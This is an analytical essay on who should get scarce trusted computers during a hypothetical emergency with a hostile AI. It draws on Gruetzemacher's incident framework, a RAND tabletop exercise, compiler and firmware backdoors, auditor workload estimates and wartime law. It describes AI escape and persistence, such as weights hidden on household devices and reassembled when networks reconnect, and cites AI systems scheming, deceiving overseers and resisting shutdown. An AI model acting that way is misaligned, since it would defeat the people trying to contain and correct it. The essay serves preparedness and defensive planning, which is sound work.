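# Military and civilian claims on scarce trusted computing during a conflict with a hostile AI

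## A hostile AI and the shortage of computers that can be trusted

Allocating trusted computing is a planning problem for a hypothetical emergency in which an AI system acts outside human control, works against the people trying to stop it, and has broken into so many computers worldwide that nobody can safely assume an ordinary machine is clean. Armed forces, the teams hunting the AI, and the operators of water plants, power grids and hospitals would all want the few machines that could still be trusted, and someone would have to decide who gets them first.

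Trusted computing here means hardware, firmware and software that people have checked well enough to rely on against a hostile AI. (This is different from the commercial standard for security chips of the same name.) Firmware is the software stored in a device's own chips, which runs before anything the user installs. Auditors, the people with the tools and skill to certify that a machine or program is clean, may well be scarcer than machines.

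### Loss of control and the stages of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher deliberately sets the bar this high to reserve the term for catastrophes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. A shortage of trusted computers is at the severe end of either definition.

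Containment means stopping the AI from operating and spreading freely. Responders do this by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Copies of the AI may survive these measures, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Neutralization means removing the surviving copies so that responders can safely relax containment. If they relax it too early, the surviving copies can spread again. Gruetzemacher gives an example of how hard the job could be. An AI splits its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) into pieces and hides them on many household devices. A small program on those devices monitors the news for signs that governments are reconnecting the networks, then reassembles the AI and restarts it.

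Recovery means restoring services and institutions after both the attack and the shutdowns that ended it. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by its speed and partly by whether people can still change course afterwards. He says that replacing the network and computing equipment outright would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage were near-existential. Present holdings suggest that nobody has enough clean machines to do it.

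### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American policy research organization, rehearsed a crisis of this kind in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning that spring. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise in which people sat in a room, heard a briefing and talked through what they would do. The participants, who needed no preparation, played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the U.S. president on security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

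Fifty people took part, and about two thirds of them were analysts.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators know that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started to take control of factories. They do not communicate.

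In the first turn, players argued about who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. They named three: hardening the defenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications, isolating data centers that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The first step covers both civilian infrastructure and military command without giving either priority.

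By the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four assumed that the AI had heavily compromised critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery, and wanted backup systems they could reset that infrastructure to, in fields such as finance, food and health care. Players also wanted a way to capture and analyze the AI quickly, and many pointed out that most of the people who could do so are in private companies.

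All four groups proposed responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but only one group raised the issue of secure communications. It noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed for that coordination. The other three may have assumed this without saying so, but the record suggests that even experienced officials can plan a response without asking which computers it will depend on.

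Players also did not know what infrastructure to defend, or how. They started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, then asked for more detail about which infrastructure was most at risk and how to take it offline in time. In two runs, players discussed the public's role. Some wanted citizens to destroy devices that might be dangerous, and others answered that vigilantes could wreck systems the response needed.

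Smith and colleagues claim a limited use for such games. A game helps when analysts do not yet know which factors in a problem matter, because the players' questions reveal them. It cannot give the probability of the event or show that a capability would work. No player in the four runs actually reset a power grid to a backup, for example. The scenario stipulated that the AI had spread everywhere, so the players' alarm at the spread is not evidence that an AI could achieve it. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so agreement across all four is slightly weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

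RAND invited serving officials from the Departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies, none of which is mainly responsible for water, power or hospitals. The scenario did not specify how many clean machines were available, so nobody had to choose between a command post and an intensive care ward. The exercise is good evidence that officials would want trusted systems for both, but it does not show how they would choose between them.

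Parts of the scenario have precedents. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems schemed, deceived their overseers or resisted shutdown. He also cites an episode from January 2026 as an example of coordination that nobody designed. It involved OpenClaw, a program for running an AI agent on one's own computer, and Moltbook, a website where such agents post messages to one another. The agents did act together through a system outside the machines they ran on, but their owners had installed them and given them access, so the episode is little guide to agents that hold machines against their owners' will. Nothing so far resembles an AI that has embedded itself in the world's factories and firmware and can wait there.

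### Why a machine that looks clean may not be

The usual remedies for an infected computer are to run a virus scan and, if that fails, to reinstall all its software. Both depend on underlying software or hardware that the user has not checked.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic demonstration that clean source code can produce an infected program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, altered a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that machines run. His first alteration made the compiler recognize the Unix login program and translate it wrongly, so that login would accept a secret password of Thompson's as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both alterations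 whenever it translated a new version of itself. He compiled this once, installed the resulting binary, and deleted both alterations from the source. After that, every compiler built from the clean source was still infected.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts that Thompson actually used his compiler attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never found it. Thompson had also subverted the disassembler, which they might have used to inspect the binary code. Wheeler estimates that an attacker who subverted a few of the most common compilers could control almost every computer in existence, directly or indirectly. He had human attackers in mind, and thought that even many military organizations could not defend against hundreds of experts working for decades.

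Thompson chose a compiler for convenience. He warned that the same kind of flaw gets harder to detect at each lower level, and that a well-installed one in microcode, the instructions inside the processor itself, would be almost impossible to find. Between the compiler and microcode is firmware, which is stored in chips on the main board, in the disk drive and in the network card. It remains in place after the disk is wiped and the operating system reinstalled. Because firmware runs first, an implant in it can alter whatever loads afterwards and return false answers to a program that tries to read the firmware.

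The chip beneath the firmware can also contain a backdoor. A designer can build one into the circuit deliberately, or an outsider can add one during manufacture, which engineers call a hardware Trojan. A hostile AI cannot alter a chip that left the factory before the AI existed, but it may still alter the firmware of an old machine that has been online. Once the AI controls factories, as in RAND's second turn, a new chip may deserve less trust than an old one.

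### What each check establishes and leaves open

The easiest way to check a program is to rebuild it. An auditor compiles the published source code again and compares the result with the installed copy. A match shows that the installed copy came from that source, provided that nobody has altered the compiler to insert code of its own, as in Thompson's attack.

Wheeler's paper analyzes and demonstrates a repair called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer first posted the idea in 1998. The method needs a second compiler with a different history. In the steps that follow, A is the suspect compiler, s is its claimed source code, T is the second compiler, and c(s, T) is the program that T produces from s. The auditor works as follows.

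1. Compile s with A itself, and confirm that c(s, A) matches A bit for bit. An infected compiler passes this test too. The step only shows that the process gives the same result each time.
2. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), has different bits from A, because T translates in its own way. But if s really is the source of A, then c(s, T) behaves just as A should.
3. Compile s again, this time with c(s, T). Since c(s, T) behaves as an honest A would, its output, c(s, c(s, T)), should match A bit for bit.

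If it matches, A contains nothing that is missing from s. The suspect compiler takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot hide anything there. If it does not match, either A contains something hidden or one of the method's assumptions has failed. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger gcc as T.

T may be slow, and may even contain malicious code, so long as that code does not affect this translation in the way that A's would. The compiler under test must give identical output for identical input, which requires care with details such as embedded timestamps. The auditor must also run everything on an isolated machine, ideally one rebuilt from trustworthy media. Wheeler recommends tools much older than the program under test, because nobody could easily have planted a trap in them for software that did not yet exist. He also prefers protected copies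 of the original media to downloads. In a conflict with a hostile AI, computers and disks locked away before the AI appeared would therefore be very valuable.

The method also extends beyond compilers. An auditor can treat everything that runs on a machine, including the software that starts it, as A, and rebuild all of it. But rebuilding cannot certify the source code. In March 2024 a software developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had deliberately put it there, and it let the holder of a secret key run commands remotely on affected systems. Rebuilding the tampered release would have reproduced the backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the same problem on a national scale. In its fictional 2028 scenario, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of an AI that writes most American software, and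 the AI inserts subtle flaws into the code it writes. When its makers find out nine months later, nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and the country has to rewrite years of infrastructure.

Hardware attestation lets a remote checker verify which software a machine loaded when it started. A security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs, then signs the record with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer placed inside. The checker compares the signed record with a list of expected fingerprints. If they match, the machine loaded the expected software, provided that the chip is trustworthy and nobody has stolen its key. The record does not show whether that software was any good, and it may not reveal an intrusion into the machine's working memory after start-up. In a conflict with a hostile AI, the AI might also tamper with the checker's own computer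 or the list stored on it, which would make every result unreliable.

The most direct evidence about the chip itself comes from taking it apart. Inspectors strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design. This can reveal an added circuit if the inspectors have an authentic design, though very small changes to the material of a transistor are hard to see. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can only infer the state of the others in the batch.

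Dismantling a random sample of boards can show that few in a batch are likely to be bad, but it can miss a small number of altered ones. If inspectors dismantle 59 boards from a hypothetical batch of 40,000 identical ones and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the batch, or 2,000 boards, are bad, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. To lower that limit to 40 boards at the same confidence, they would have to destroy about 2,900. Both figures assume that inspectors never overlook an alteration. An adversary that altered only the 20 boards bound for one headquarters would almost certainly escape detection in the sample of 59, and would still have about a one in five chance of escaping it in the sample of 2,900. Methods such as X-rays or comparing a chip's power use with that of a known good one spare the hardware but give weaker evidence.

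### Why auditors may run short before machines do

These checks differ greatly in how much human labor they take. With software, one expert's work may serve thousands of users. Wheeler expects that few people will want to perform diverse double-compiling themselves, and proposes that a trusted organization do it once for each release and publish the fingerprint of the verified binary. Everyone else can then compare fingerprints in moments, though they have to do it on a clean machine, since a compromised one can display a false match. For hardware, somebody has to go to each machine or bring it in, open it, read out its firmware with separate equipment, and keep watch over it afterwards.

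Suppose a country finds 40,000 sealed computers in warehouses, and sampling has shown that their make is probably sound. The numbers in this example are invented. The country has 200 auditors, who each work ten hours a day and take four hours to audit one computer. Together they audit 500 computers a day and finish in 80 days.

Gruetzemacher expects an adversarial AI to use persuasion and deception against people who try to remove it, so a careful authority might not rely on a single auditor. If two auditors must each examine every machine, the rate falls to 250 a day and the job takes 160 days. Certificates also expire, because a machine that someone has since connected, moved or repaired may no longer be clean. If auditors must re-examine every machine after 60 days, the largest stock they can keep certified is the daily rate times 60.

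| Auditors | Auditors per machine | Machines per day | Days to check 40,000 once | Largest stock kept certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 30,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 250 | 160 | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 750 | 53 | 45,000 |
| 300 | 2 | 375 | 107 | 22,500 |

In three of the four cases, the 40,000 machines can never all be in certified use at once, and finding more machines would not help.

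Training more auditors helps, but slowly. Suppose that half of the original 200 stop work for 30 days and each trains one newcomer, with one auditor per machine. The country loses 7,500 checks during that month. Afterwards it has 300 auditors, who do 250 more checks a day than before, so it breaks even on day 60. Until then, it has completed fewer checks in total than it would have without the training, and the decision looks like a mistake to people waiting for a machine.

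The result is sensitive to the hours spent on each machine. If shared fingerprints and good tools cut that time from four hours to one, 200 auditors working alone could clear 2,000 machines a day and keep 120,000 certified, and the limit would then be the supply of machines in the warehouses. Whether auditors or machines run out first therefore depends on how much work must be done by hand at each machine, which depends on how deeply the AI has penetrated. Experts can share most of the work if the AI is confined to ordinary software, but not if it has reached firmware and chips. Auditors also need clean machines, so part of any trusted stock must be used to certify the rest.

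### Who holds assured hardware today

The best-documented source of assured hardware in the United States is military. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an office of the Defense Department, accredits companies that design, make, package and test chips. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, traces the program to 2004, when the department signed an annual contract with IBM for access to advanced chips from a source it trusted. IBM later sold the business to the manufacturer GlobalFoundries, whose plant in Malta, New York, is now accredited as a Category 1A trusted supplier, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*. The program at one time had 49 accredited suppliers.

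*Trusted Supplier Program*, DMEA's public description of the scheme, defines "trusted" as confidence that comes from assessing the people and processes that produce a component. An accredited supplier keeps an unbroken chain of custody and guards against tampering. This supervision of the factory is meant to protect against spies, saboteurs and counterfeiters. It would protect against a hostile AI only to the extent that the factory's own computers remained uncompromised, and accreditation doesn't cover firmware that someone later loads onto the finished board.

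The program is also narrow, requiring defense buyers to use an accredited supplier only for chips custom-designed or adapted for a military purpose. A participant in a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, noted that ordinary commercial parts make up most of the microelectronics in the department's mission-critical systems, and that the rules do not address them. So a weapon can contain a trusted chip and still depend on dozens of others that nobody has vouched for.

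DMEA gives no production figures but describes the government's needs as typically low in volume. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a presentation from a defense industry association, puts government at 2 percent of world demand for semiconductors. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that the United States makes 12 percent of the world's semiconductors by value, down from 37 percent in 1990, and that neither the department nor its contractors can afford dedicated plants for the most advanced chips. Most of those chips come from foreign-owned factories abroad. The department has no source of its own for the kind of hardware that analyzing a captured AI would require.

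The department has looked for a way to trust chips from commercial plants, an approach called quantifiable assurance. According to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), the older program protects only fabrication, while the newer one follows a chip through its whole life and better protects its integrity. If the new approach worked, it would greatly enlarge the pool of usable hardware. But according to a study on the U.S. Air Force website, the department told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until someone had proved the new method at least as protective as the old.

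The department also cannot easily tell what it already has. MeriTalk's *GAO Warns DoD on Supply Chain Blind Spots* describes a GAO review of purchases from 2020 to 2024, which found that efforts to collect data on suppliers are disjointed and cover a small portion of the defense industry. The department knows little about most of its suppliers, especially the makers of basic parts. GAO recommended that it set priorities for combining its data and test contract terms that would require suppliers to disclose where goods come from, and the department agreed. Such patchy records would be a poor basis for deciding which machines to pull from which warehouses in the first week of an emergency.

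The public record contains even less about the people who could certify more machines. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) describes a Joint Federated Assurance Center, which the department had recently set up to coordinate its hardware and software assurance skills and support its programs. The center draws on the right kind of specialists, but the testimony does not give their number. The National Academies committee noted that the department relies on contractors to design its custom chips, and urged it to keep its own design expertise, perhaps in a center of excellence for chip design and security. Together with the RAND players' remark about where AI talent works, this suggests that the armed forces hold much of the hardware that already has some assurance, while private firms employ many of the people who could certify more. A water utility has neither, except perhaps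 some old equipment that was never connected to a network.

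## Three rival claims: defense, containment and civilian survival

In disputes over trusted computing, "military" and "civilian" can describe either what a machine is for or who controls it. The armed forces hold much of the assured hardware and private firms employ many of the auditors, but both can do military or civilian work. Army engineers might use an army computer to restart a city's water pumps, while a private company runs the software that sends ammunition to the front. A rule that puts civilians first therefore has to specify whether it favors civilian uses or civilian control.

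| Purpose | Military control | Civilian control |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | A headquarters' message system | A contractor's repair depot for fighter aircraft |
| Containment | A cyber unit searching military networks for the AI | An AI company studying a captured copy |
| Civilian survival | Army engineers running a city's water plant | A city hospital's intensive care ward |

Purpose is a better basis for ranking requests than control, because it determines what people lose if the authority refuses. A ranking by control could put a base's payroll office ahead of the intensive care ward, or a video-streaming company ahead of the army engineers at the water plant. Control still matters because it affects whether a machine keeps doing the work that justified its allocation, who can inspect it, and sometimes whether an enemy state may lawfully attack it.

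### What each claim covers

A defense claim is a request for trusted computing to keep armed forces able to fight, deter and command. The computers would carry orders between headquarters and units, confirm that an order is genuine, process radar and missile-warning data, and track fuel and ammunition. Recruiting and payroll fall outside the claim, at least in the short run.

A containment claim is a request for trusted computing to find, isolate and remove the hostile AI, whoever does the work. Cloud engineers would need clean consoles to shut down servers and confirm that they had stopped. Network engineers would need clean machines to reconfigure routers and look for traffic between copies of the AI. Analysts would need somewhere safe to run a captured copy. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) recommends using a machine with no outside connection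 to study rogue AI in realistic environments.

A civilian survival claim is a request for trusted computing to run a service whose loss would kill people within days or weeks, such as water, power, food distribution or emergency care. Operators would use the computing to control pumps and chlorine dosing, balance supply and demand on the power grid, route food deliveries and dispatch ambulances. The time limit excludes courts, schools and tax offices, whose loss causes harm more slowly, so the category is narrower than official lists of essential functions. Applied strictly, the limit also excludes seed and fertilizer supply, whose failure could starve people a year later, so the authority would have to revisit it in a long emergency.

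The three claims do not always compete for the same hardware. Running a captured copy of a large AI model may take racks of advanced chips, which would be little use to a pumping station that needs one modest industrial computer. But auditors have to certify both kinds of machine, so the claims still compete for auditors. The auditors' own machines don't clearly belong to any one claim, because they are used to certify machines for all three.

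### Why much of containment is civilian work

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure responders have to disrupt. The mildest affects no more than one data center, and the AI's developers may be able to manage it alone. The second includes shutting down groups of servers or whole cloud regions, cutting networks, and disabling or recalling robots. The most severe is a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power and factories. He would reserve that for when human disempowerment is imminent, because it would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

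Gruetzemacher expects the stronger measures against an AI that actively resists to require authorization at the level of national security. A president can order a cloud region offline, but the operator's engineers will usually be the people who know how to do it. Players in RAND's exercise also found that they depended on operators. Smith and colleagues report that the government would have limited means of monitoring the AI's behavior and would need information from the owners or operators of affected networks. Shutting down robots and vehicles would also require cooperation from the companies that make, sell and deploy them, and some of those companies are abroad.

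AI laboratories, cloud operators, network carriers and civilian cyber agencies might therefore do most of the containment. The armed forces would have to clean their own networks, and they might have to seize or destroy a data center whose owner could not or would not shut it down. Nobody has tested this division of labor in a real incident, and more of the work would shift to the military if the AI defended itself with hijacked drones. Troops who disable those drones are doing containment, under the definition used here, as well as fighting.

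If the authority classifies all containment work as military, it may send trusted computers to commands that lack access to the infected networks while a telecom carrier's engineers wait for theirs. If it classifies the work as civilian, those engineers could have to wait behind every military request, including requests that do nothing to stop the AI.

### Why defense is a separate claim

Deterrence works on an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behavior. Generous and his co-authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, think it might make no sense against a powerful AI outside human control. Such an AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make retaliation frightening, and even physical force may stop working once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing and energy. They think deterrence could still work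 in some scenarios, though.

A defense claim therefore depends mostly on how human rivals would behave. A submarine force can do little about an AI hidden in household routers, but a neighboring state might take advantage if that force lost contact with its commanders. RAND's players worried about this and asked for ways to deter "opportunistic aggression" by China and other states while the United States dealt with the cyberattack. Their worry is not evidence that anyone would attack, and a rival whose own computers are infected may be unable to start a war, which would weaken the defense claim.

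The same players also wanted a back channel to China for coordinating a response to the AI. Trusted machines at each end would serve containment. They might also reduce the need for defense by letting each government explain movements that could otherwise look like preparations for war. The strength of a defense claim therefore depends partly on how the authority treats requests unrelated to weapons.

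### What the law of armed conflict says about shared machines

If a human state is also fighting, putting soldiers and civilians on the same trusted machine could expose the civilians to attack. The law of armed conflict treats an object as either civilian, which enemy forces may not target, or a military objective. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the accepted two-part test. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For a computer, the test depends mainly on its present or intended use, and a contract between its owner and the armed forces is not enough to make it a military objective.

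In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged, possibly by a near miss. Kahn (2026) reported that the attacks forced the facilities offline and interrupted banking and payments. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centers in a military operation. No public information shows whether any armed force was using the centers. If no armed force was using them or was almost certain to use them later, the strikes were unlawful.

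*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, distinguishes a data center that the military owns or operates, which is a lawful target, from one that a cloud company runs for civilian work, which is not. In the less clear case, where one building does both kinds of work, the prevailing legal view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. A legal scholar told The Intercept (2026) that mixing military and civilian work could itself raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or increases the foreseeable harm to civilians.

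Even then, the attacker may not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage it expects. The United States and Israel hold that damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible object does not count in this assessment, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it does. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable physical harm to people elsewhere, such as patients who lose critical medical services.

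Suppose one trusted server controls a city's water pumps and also schedules artillery ammunition, and an attacker can't destroy the military function without destroying the civilian one. In an ordinary war, the water company and the army might each move their software to another server. If trusted servers are scarce, neither can, so destroying this one would bring the attacker a larger military advantage and also do more harm to civilians. The shortage could therefore make the attack either easier or harder to justify.

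The defending state must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) recommends that states, where feasible, separate the systems used in military operations from civilian ones, physically or technically. South Korea's armed forces have their own data center, and according to Just Security, North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. But states may consider military success when judging what is feasible, so a government short of trusted machines could argue that full separation is not. It could still choose which systems to combine, for example by putting a command system on the same machine as a tax archive rather than a hospital's records.

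People face similar risks. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and UNIDIR leaves open whether helping to run a dual-use data center could count as direct participation. ICRC (2025) urges states to avoid involving civilians in armed conflict at all. An auditor who repeatedly clears weapons computers near the front would probably be at greater risk than one who works at a water plant, and a country with 200 auditors cannot easily replace either.

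None of this law restrains a hostile AI. The legal scholar Dustin Lewis finds that current international law essentially presupposes that its legal agents are humans, not artificial agents. States remain bound when they use AI in war because, as the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* explains, the law is "technologically neutral". But if an AI answers to nobody, there is no government to hold to those obligations. A fight against such an AI alone might not count as an armed conflict, because the usual definition, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, requires force between states or protracted violence involving organized armed groups. Against a hostile AI, the reason to keep military and civilian work on separate machines is technical, because an intruder that gets in through one job may reach the other.

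### Hard cases

A power grid that serves both a military base and a city can create all three claims. Computers that restore electricity to pumping stations and hospitals serve civilian survival, while those needed only for the line to the base serve defense. Responders may also want trusted controls to shut off parts of the grid and deprive the AI of power, which is a containment claim on the same control room. If the operator could classify the whole grid as defense, every shop and office in the city would share the base's priority. The authority would do better to classify each control function separately.

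A military hospital that treats civilians serves civilian survival, although an army runs it. If claims were sorted by who controls the facility, its civilian patients would depend on whatever computing the armed forces chose to spare from their own share. Listing the hospital under both headings could get it two allocations for the same wards. Military medical facilities have special protection in war, but the ICRC's 2024 report on challenges to humanitarian law lists use as a command-and-control center among the acts that can forfeit it. A commander who used the hospital's trusted server to direct troops would therefore put the patients at risk, even though an attacker would still have to give a warning first and the building would still have to meet the test for a military objective.

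At a port that handles food and munitions, the two purposes may share cranes, schedules and computers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the port would need 12 trusted machines to move food alone, 10 to move munitions alone, and 15 to move both. Counting food first assigns 12 machines to survival and 3 to defense, while counting munitions first assigns 5 to survival and 10 to defense. The split changes because both cargoes need 7 of the same machines. The authority should record those 7 under both claims but supply them once, at the higher of the two priorities, so that the port's allotment doesn't depend on which claim is filed first.

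Nuclear command and control is a defense claim, since its purpose is to deter other states and keep the weapons under a government's command. An unauthorized launch could kill far more civilians than the failure of a water system, but counting nuclear command as a survival claim for that reason would admit almost any weapon, since losing a war can also kill civilians. It is more useful to distinguish preventing an unauthorized launch from being able to launch on order. Officials might prevent an unauthorized launch partly by disconnecting equipment, which could take fewer trusted computers but would weaken deterrence. If they suspect that the AI is already inside the command network, the search for it is a containment claim under military control.

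A payment system is a survival function only if food stops moving without it and nothing can replace it in time. Just Security applies a similar test to attacks, under which the trouble that people in Dubai had reaching their bank data would count as civilian harm only if it eventually led to physical consequences such as severe hunger. If a government can guarantee wholesalers' bills or issue paper ration coupons, food can move while the payment system is down. If it can do neither, the survival claim covers the computers that settle bills for food and the fuel to deliver it, but not those that handle share trading. RAND's players asked for backups for finance in general, which is much more than survival requires. Coupons take time to print and distribute, so the payment system might have a survival claim only for the first two weeks.

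## The argument for serving containment and defense first

A government might decide that no hospital or water company gets a trusted computer until the people fighting the AI have all they can use.

1. While the AI is uncontained, it can retake systems that responders have restored.
2. Its position improves with time.
3. Defeat would cost more than any delay in civilian relief.
4. Trusted computing materially improves the chance of containment.
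5. Therefore containment claims come first.

The claim that the AI can retake restored systems matters most, because it should persuade even someone who cares only about keeping civilians alive this month. A water plant that restarts on Monday and is back under the AI's control by Friday supplies its city for only four days. If restored plants would stay safe, the authority would have to ask people to go without water now to avert a larger danger later, which is much harder to justify. Putting the armed forces ahead of civilians as well would require a further premise about human enemies, since this argument doesn't concern soldiers.

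### Gruetzemacher's framework

Much of the reasoning behind these premises comes from Gruetzemacher, who writes about when to shut infrastructure down and does not discuss how to allocate clean computers. He argues that a response plan helps only if people can still regain control, and that otherwise the only useful work is to build systems beforehand that keep a crisis from becoming hopeless.

He distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, many AI systems might interact faster than people can follow and exhaust something vital, such as electricity. Breaking the links between the systems ends the trouble, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. An adversary, such as a hostile AI, adapts to whatever responders do. For this case he recommends deliberate escalation, in which responders delay each step until they have verified that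 they can safely undo it.

Containment cuts off five things that Gruetzemacher calls the AI's "survival dependencies". He ranks them roughly by how much harm a shutdown would do to people, from least to most: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. He argues that an AI operating worldwide needs all five, but one operating in a single region may survive with only some of them. Responders may not know which machines the AI is using, so they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately.

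| Class | What responders disrupt | Measures against an adversary | Measures after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, an AI built to counter the hostile one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks |
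| 2 | Power, production | Shutdown of critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting of cross-border links |

Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class of measures by the damage those measures would cause. A government should order a Class 2 shutdown only if the threat is worse than the near-certain catastrophe the shutdown would cause. This rule of proportion is hard to reconcile with the premise that defeat outweighs *any* delay in civilian relief. To apply the rule to computers, a government would have to estimate how many people the delay would kill.

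Gruetzemacher argues that relaxing containment before neutralizing the AI would return responders to roughly where they started, or leave them worse off, because a revived AI might have learned from its failed attempt. But he concedes that recovery can begin once the AI is contained, though it would be easier with the AI gone. His framework therefore supports putting containment ahead of hospitals and other civilian relief until containment holds, but not until the last copy of the AI is found.

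No incident has tested this theoretical framework. Gruetzemacher calls parts of it underdeveloped and leaves out how responders would detect the AI or verify that it was gone. This gap is serious because every step of the plan lasts until that verification.

### Whether the AI could retake restored systems

Organizations have already had to remove a skilled intruder who might come back. In 2020 they discovered that hackers had entered many public and private networks, partly through tampered updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program. The U.S. government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, then published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, which divides the work into three phases: finding the intruder and preparing the network, removing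 the intruder and rebuilding devices, and checking that the eviction worked.

For the middle phase, CISA (2021) told organizations to expect three to five days without an internet connection and to plan for disruption to their work. Even then, CISA claimed in its announcement only that following the guidance would "reduce the likelihood" that the intruder would keep a foothold. The intruders were human spies, and the organizations had plenty of clean machines elsewhere to work from. A hostile AI that had compromised most of the world's computers could presumably try again more often and from more places.

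The strength of the argument for containment first depends on how fast the AI retakes restored systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 200 water plants out of action and can restore 10 a week. If the AI retakes a quarter of the working plants each week, the number in service levels off at 40, where weekly losses equal the 10 plants restored. If it retakes only 2 percent a week, all 200 are running in the 26th week, compared with the 20th if it retook none. At the higher rate, most cities don't get their water back until someone contains the AI, so the argument for containment first looks strong. At the lower rate, civilian restoration works well without it.

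Re-compromise lowers the value of early civilian relief but doesn't eliminate it. Even in the bad case, a restored water plant runs for four weeks on average before it is compromised again. People die within days without water, so those four weeks could keep a city's residents alive while the containment teams work.

One objection is that operators could keep a restored plant off the network. The AI would then need another way in, such as a contractor's infected laptop or a person it had persuaded to help. Gruetzemacher builds on work by two RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, who want to design infrastructure around physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get past. This would push an attacker toward methods that often fail or give it away. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to that work on the Effective Altruism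 Forum, notes that such safeguards, if they succeeded, would protect against a superintelligent AI controlled by a criminal or a rogue state as well as one outside human control. A claim with such large consequences needs more evidence than a design proposal can provide.

The best answer to the objection is that many services work poorly in isolation. A power grid has to balance supply and demand across a region, and a food distributor has to know what the shops need. Staff can do some of this by telephone and paper, but slowly, and the AI may control the telephones. So the premise is stronger for the grid than for a town's pumping station, which a few people can run by hand or from one disconnected computer. If the station can stay disconnected, the danger that the AI will retake it is a poor reason to delay serving it.

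### Time and the cost of defeat

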